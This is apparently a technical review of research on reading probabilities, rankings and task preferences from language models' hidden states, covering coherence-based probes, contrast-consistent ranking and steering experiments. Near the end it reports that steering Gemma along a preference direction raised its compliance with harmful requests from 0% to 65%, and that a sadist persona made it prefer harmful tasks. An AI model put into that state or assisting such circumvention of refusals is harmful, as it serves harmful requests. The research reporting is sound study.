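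This shortcut doesn't work for thresholds, because "greater than 15" can be likely or unlikely depending on the dice. But if between a quarter and a third of the test questions ask about an exact total, a probe that used it for those and gave 0.5 to all the others would be perfectly coherent and have a correlation of about 0.6 with the truth, compared with 0.733 for the actual method. Wording alone could therefore explain much of the result, but probably not all of it. Separate scores for the threshold questions would help settle this, but Zhu, Yan and Griffiths report only overall scores.

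Better-designed questions could also separate wording from probability. For example, "an odd number" and "an even number" are complements, but neither uses negation. "A number other than 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5" does use negation, but has a probability of only 1/6 on a six-sided die. CCS-style normalisation would be less suitable than such questions, because events with "other than" are more probable on average.

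### Sign and temperature

As with CCS, the training doesn't determine which direction means "likely", because neither loss changes if the encoder and decoder both reverse their use of $z_1$. Gemma's results show this ambiguity. The recovered probabilities correlated with the truth at 0.77 to 0.89 in the five later layers tested, but at −0.47 to −0.79 in the four earlier ones, where the method tended to give likely events low probabilities. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths do not describe a rule for choosing the sign, but knowing that one event is more likely than not would be enough.

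They also had to choose the factor of 5 that converts $z_1$ to log odds. They call it a temperature, which normally means a number to divide by, but they must have multiplied by it. Dividing would keep all the outputs near 0.5, and the version without the sign flip could not then have reached an incoherence of 0.346. They gave the temperature the same value as $\beta$, though the theory does not require the two to be equal.

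The probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one whatever factor multiplies $z_1$, so checking their sum can't detect a wrong factor. For an event with $z_1 = -0.322$, factors of 1, 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.42, 0.167 and 0.038. Its complement, with $z_1 = 0.322$, gets 0.58, 0.833 and 0.962.

The choice of factor does affect the incoherence score when the two values aren't exact opposites. If the encoder gives $-0.3$ for an event and $0.4$ for its complement, the probabilities add up to 1.02 with a factor of 1 and 1.06 with a factor of 5. A smaller factor moves every probability towards 0.5, which makes a probe look more coherent. Incoherence scores are therefore hard to compare between methods unless the methods' outputs vary by similar amounts.

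### Three or more options

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tested only events and their complements. Their method doesn't extend directly to three options, because the probability of one option no longer determines the others. If {1,2} has a probability of 1/3, {3,4} could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, so no fixed change to $z_1$ could turn the first probability into the second.

One could still easily check the recovered probabilities on three options, since the questions already cover totals below, equal to and above a given number. The table shows how different errors in the log odds would affect the recovered probabilities for two six-sided dice.

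| Log odds | Below 7 | Exactly 7 | Above 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 1.00 |
| Halved | 0.458 | 0.309 | 0.458 | 1.23 |
| Doubled | 0.338 | 0.038 | 0.338 | 0.71 |
| Sign reversed | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 2.00 |

In every row, the probabilities of each event and its complement still add up to one, so only the three-way total shows the errors. A researcher could therefore choose the sign and temperature without labels by making the three-way totals as close to one as possible. As with any additivity constraint, the resulting probabilities could still be coherent but wrong.

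The researchers suggest three extensions. The first is to add the product rule, $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$, as a constraint. The second is to intervene on hidden states to see whether changing $z_1$ makes Gemma's written answers more coherent. The third is to apply the approach to other constraints and kinds of input, such as images of one object from different angles. No direct follow-up seems to have appeared by October 2026.

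### Newer models and broader tests

Reading probabilities from hidden states is most useful when a model's written answers are poor, and the best models now give better ones. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models. When the models gave probabilities for mutually exclusive possibilities in separate calls, the median total was within 0.02 of one. All seven were also nearly consistent when the prompt stated every number needed for a synthetic calculation, so dice questions would probably be too easy for them if they could reason first.

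Larger inconsistencies appeared when the models had to infer something that the prompt left unstated, such as whether a news source is careful. If $z$ stands for the possible answers, the probability of a claim $X$ should satisfy

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z) .$$

The average gap between the two sides was 0.08 in log odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near one half.

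In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. Part of this is unavoidable, because two different estimates of one probability can't both be right. But the right-hand side was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases. Inconsistency was a useful sign of error, but replacing the direct answer with the calculated one usually didn't make it more accurate. Similarly, in the dice experiment, coherence improved but accuracy didn't.

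In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) check many events at once. They treat a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculate the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this profit is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the answers. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of stock returns, but 0.8167 to the combined range instead of their sum, 0.7833. Betting a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

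Across 15 models, the average profit varied from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this doesn't mean that making a given model coherent will make it accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the same measure as a training penalty, but notes that it doesn't restrict which coherent probabilities a model adopts. The measure would also suit probes, because applying it to all the dice questions at once would catch errors of scale that checking complements misses.

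*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can fail a coherence test either because its beliefs are incoherent or because the method of measuring them is faulty. Coherent outputs from the autoencoder don't by themselves show that the model's own estimates are coherent either, because training pushes the autoencoder's outputs for complements towards coherence regardless.

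*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many different responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive performance a single stated probability can match. For the best models, the figure was over 90%, which is a reason to doubt that capable models have much better estimates than the ones they state. However, the method infers beliefs from the models' outputs, so it would miss information that never affects those outputs.

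Researchers still look for probabilities in hidden states, but they use labels. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests whether linear probes can read a model's beliefs about a user's flight preferences, before and after new evidence. The probes learn from the known values of an ideal Bayesian assistant, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe could find a probability using additivity alone.

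## Rankings and preferences without human labels

A probe can also learn a scale from comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger or which of two tasks a model picks, without a known value for any item. A ranking contains much less information than a set of values, so it matters what kind of scale the comparisons can support.

### From yes-no questions to rankings

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) adapts CCS to ordered items, such as countries ranked by size. CCS looks for a direction that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. The simplest adaptation keeps the CCS loss and changes only the question, to "Is Russia more in terms of size than Canada?" followed by "Yes" or "No". Eight items give 28 pairs, so a single ranking can supply enough training data. But the model has to process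 every pair, and the answers can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

The other versions run the model once per item, on text such as "The size of Canada is", and take the hidden state at the position where the answer would go. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid turns each hidden state into a score $s$. Single numbers can always be sorted, so these scores can't give a circular ranking, although Stoehr and colleagues worry that they could.

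The pointwise versions have a loss for each pair or triple of items. For items $A$ and $B$, the margin loss is

$$\min\{\max(0,\ s_A-s_B+m),\ \max(0,\ s_B-s_A+m)\} = \max(0,\ m-|s_A-s_B|) ,$$

with $m=0.2$. The left-hand side charges for whichever order is cheaper. The simpler form on the right shows that the loss only asks the two scores to be at least 0.2 apart. The triplet loss adds a third item $C$, and asks one of the other two to be closer to $C$ than the other is:

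$$\max\left(0,\ m-\big|\,|s_C-s_A|-|s_C-s_B|\,\big|\right).$$

The listwise version considers all items at once. For each item and each rank $k$, the probe outputs a number that should be 1 if the item has at least rank $k$ and 0 otherwise. With four items, a correct probe gives:

| Item's rank | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
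| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The researcher knows the totals without knowing which item has which rank. The loss penalises outputs that don't match these totals, and a confidence term pushes each output towards 0 or 1. Constraining the totals is the ranking counterpart of requiring options to sum to one. It has the same weakness, since all 24 orders of the four items give the same totals.

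The margin and triplet losses don't favour the correct order either. Their totals over all pairs or triples stay the same if two items swap scores. For example, a probe that ranks countries by area (Russia, Canada, China, United States) can have exactly the same loss as one that ranks them by population (China, United States, Russia, Canada).

Restricting the probe to a linear function hardly narrows the possible orders within a single ranking. The rankings average between four and nine items, and the two smaller models have hidden states with 768 entries, so a linear probe can usually put the items in any order. The order the search finds must therefore depend on which differences between the hidden states are most prominent. Mentioning size in the prompt presumably helps make size one of them.

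### Results against prompting

Stoehr and colleagues used 1,278 rankings from six datasets. Some depend on facts, such as the heights of buildings or the intensity of adjectives ("small", "tiny", "microscopic"), while others depend on the prompt, such as product reviews ordered by how favourable they are. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the models to compare pairs, rate items from 0 to 10, or write out the whole ranking.

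The probes did better than prompting in DeBERTa and GPT-2, which have 100 to 124 million parameters. In MPT-7B (seven billion parameters), the gap was narrower, and the probes did at least as well as prompting. The triplet loss worked best overall. Because prompting improved with model size, these results are weak evidence about whether probes would still have an advantage in current models.

As with CCS, the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale is high, so the researchers reversed a predicted order whenever that improved its score. Pairwise accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%, and if the direction is chosen separately for each ranking, a random order of five items gets about 66% of pairs right on average. In the example above, reversing the population order gets four of the six area comparisons right. The written answers were also reversed when that improved their score, so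 this doesn't explain why the probes beat them, but it makes all the scores look better.

The main experiment tested each probe on the same ranking it was trained on. This is acceptable for probes trained without the correct order, but it is a problem for the labelled probes used as an upper limit, because they could fit almost any order of so few items.

A second, more informative experiment trained probes on several rankings and tested them on others, so one direction had to work for all of them. The probes transferred best between similar rankings, such as two lists of adjectives, and those trained without labels did almost as well as those trained with them. This is reasonable evidence that rankings of the same kind share a direction.

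### What an order leaves open

Even a perfect ranking gives no information about distances or ratios. The scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 rank the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 correctly, and so do 0.1, 0.11, 0.2 and 0.9, although the first set resembles a logarithmic scale and the second is close to a linear one.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest plotting the scores to inspect the distances between items, but the loss influences those distances. The best-performing method uses a triplet loss, which discourages even spacing whatever the real distances are. If three items score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle item is equally far from the other two, so the loss is 0.2 when it serves as $C$, whereas with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 the loss is zero whichever item serves as $C$.

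### Fitting a scale to choices

Repeated choices contain more information than a ranking, because choices between options of similar value should be less consistent. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report from 2026, uses this consistency to build a scale. In each trial, Gemma-3-27B, an open model, chose one of two tasks and completed it. The 10,000 tasks included real user queries, competition maths problems and harmful requests.

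Each task then received a utility $\mu$, a number that summarises how readily the model chooses it. The fitted model of choice is

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A-\mu_B) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities are each chosen half the time. A gap of 1 means that the model picks the better task 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98%. Utilities from three repeat runs had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. Maths and fiction came out high and harmful requests low.

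The formula uses only differences between utilities, so the utilities form an interval scale, and a task with a utility of 2 is not "twice as preferred" as one with a utility of 1. The unit comes from the randomness in the model's choices. If the model always chose the same way, large gaps between utilities would fit the data about as well as even larger ones, and the data would determine only the order of the tasks.

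### A probe trained on the model's own choices

The report's probe is a ridge regression that predicts a task's utility from the hidden state at the start of the model's turn, when the prompt contains a single task and no choice. On new tasks, whose utilities came from a separate set of choices, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.86. It fell only to 0.82 on topics missing from the probe's training data.

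The utilities are still labels, one for each training task, even though no human had to judge how attractive the tasks are. They come from the model's behaviour, as do the labels for Zhu and colleagues' probe for the model's own sums. This method has the same limitation, since the probe is poorly suited to finding a preference that never affects the model's choices. Anything else that affects those choices also affects the labels. In a replication on GPT-OSS-120B, the model refused about 35% of the harmful requests, which probably made the utilities for harmful requests less reliable.

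A probe could predict utilities just by recognising the kind of task, since maths problems tend to be popular. To check this, the report fitted a probe to the vectors that a small text-embedding model produces from text. On new topics, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the utilities. A reader objected that the embedding model was too small for a fair comparison. A probe on a much larger one did nearly as well as the probe on Gemma before instruction tuning, which had reached 0.63. The content of a task therefore predicts more of its utility than the smaller model's result suggested.

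*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, used the larger embedding model throughout. It used 6,000 tasks and added a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. On new topics, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, both higher than those for the text embeddings.

### Changing what the model prefers

A stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. The original report added instructions such as "You hate cheese" and compared the resulting changes in the probe's output and in Gemma's choices. The correlation between these changes was 0.95 for tasks about the topic, and 0.86 when the topic appeared in a different kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese.

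Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which expressed either interest in something or distaste for it. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task that matched this sentence had the largest change in probe output among 50 tasks. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe for descriptive features would miss such an edit. This seems too strong, because the text contains words like "fascinated" and "dull", which a probe could combine with the topic of the task.

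Role-play gave less stable results. When told to play a sadist called Damien Kross, Gemma preferred harmful tasks. In the original report, the probe's correlation with the sadist's utilities was −0.16, so it did not predict them. Gilg and colleagues got +0.24 for the same character, using a different layer, token and set of tasks. That is better than the −0.15 correlation between Gemma's default preferences and the sadist's, but it explains only about 6% of the variation.

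They also compared 500 harmful requests with harmless versions, each followed by a response that carried out the request. At the end of the response in Gemma, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower by default but 1.15 higher with the sadist prompt. The text-embedding probe still scored them lower with that prompt. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the sadist prompt shrank the gap but did not reverse it.

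### Adding the direction to a task

The original report added the probe's direction to the hidden states of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. In 300 pairs where Gemma's choice varied, this moved the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions had almost no effect.

Gilg and colleagues got a far larger effect at layer 23, where the strongest push moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99. They chose the range of pushes after seeing the results, but that choice can't plausibly explain an effect this large. The layer probably explains much of the improvement. Interventions worked best in layers 17 to 26, whereas the original probe came from layer 31, where utilities were easiest to read.

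The same method barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe there was more accurate than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.95. In a pilot with ten pairs, pushes about as strong as those used on Gemma moved the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, and pushes up to 40 times stronger moved it by at most 0.17. In Gemma, removing the direction from the hidden states left 98–99% of choices unchanged, while removing random directions changed more of them. So pushing along the direction can control Gemma's choices, even though the direction isn't necessary for making them.

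It is also unclear what the direction represents. A reader of the original report suggested that it might mark text the model is likely to continue with, rather than text it values. The reply was that the probe is applied to each task alone, outside any choice. This addresses the objection for the probe's readings, but the interventions could still work by making one task more salient. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out.

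The direction also separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. Steering along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A general signal of approval or willingness fits these results at least as well as a preference between tasks.

### Finding utility from lotteries

Hänni's proposal to find concepts by the relations they satisfy would need no choices at all. Suppose that a lottery $L$ gives outcome $A$ with probability $p$ and outcome $B$ otherwise. In expected utility theory, its utility is the probability-weighted sum over these exclusive outcomes:

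$$U(L) = p\,U(A) + (1-p)\,U(B) .$$

The search would be for a direction whose outputs satisfy this equation for many lotteries. Unlike a ranking, the equation constrains the distances between utilities. If a fair coin toss between $A$ and $C$ has the same utility as $B$, then the utility of $B$ is halfway between those of $A$ and $C$.

Like the additivity constraint on masses, the equation doesn't determine the unit or the sign, and a constant probe satisfies it. It doesn't determine the zero either, but the zero of an interval scale is arbitrary. One known preference would fix the sign.

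The serious weakness is that other quantities pass too. Take a lottery with a 25% chance of a weekend in Paris and a 75% chance of a book:

| Quantity | Weekend in Paris | Book | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Price in dollars | 800 | 20 | 215 |
| Hours of entertainment | 48 | 8 | 18 |

The last column is 0.25 times the first value plus 0.75 times the second in every row. The expected value of any quantity $g$ is defined as $p\,g(A)+(1-p)\,g(B)$, the same equation that was supposed to identify utility. A probe for expected price therefore has zero loss, and so does a probe for any weighted sum of price and utility.

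A linear probe can find only quantities that the model represents. Models probably represent only a minority of quantities, but money is likely to be among them. Hänni considers it reasonable to look for a direction for expected monetary value in a model such as GPT-4. He suggests using prompts or fine-tuning to make utility more prominent, but a search that relies on prominence can still find something other than utility.

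Hänni also describes a version based on preferences instead of utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any preferences between lotteries that satisfy a few axioms can be represented by expected utility. One axiom is independence, which *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* defines as the requirement that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which is preferred. Hänni would turn each axiom into a loss for a feature that compares two lotteries. This doesn't solve the problem, because ranking lotteries by expected price satisfies every axiom.

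The constraint could also penalise correct values. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* argues against the independence axiom and defends preferring a lottery to any of its outcomes. For example, a parent with one toy and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child. If giving the toy to either child has a utility of 5, the equation also assigns 5 to the coin toss, so the constraint would penalise a probe that correctly gave the toss a higher value.

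Observed choices can separate utility from price, which lotteries can't. If a model reliably picks a $20 book over a $50 lamp, a probe for price gets that pair wrong. Such choices are labels, though a search that already used lotteries might need only a few. One could also withhold the choices during training and use them to score the result, much as the dice experiment used the true probabilities. The two studies of task preferences don't test Hänni's equation, because the models chose between tasks, not lotteries.
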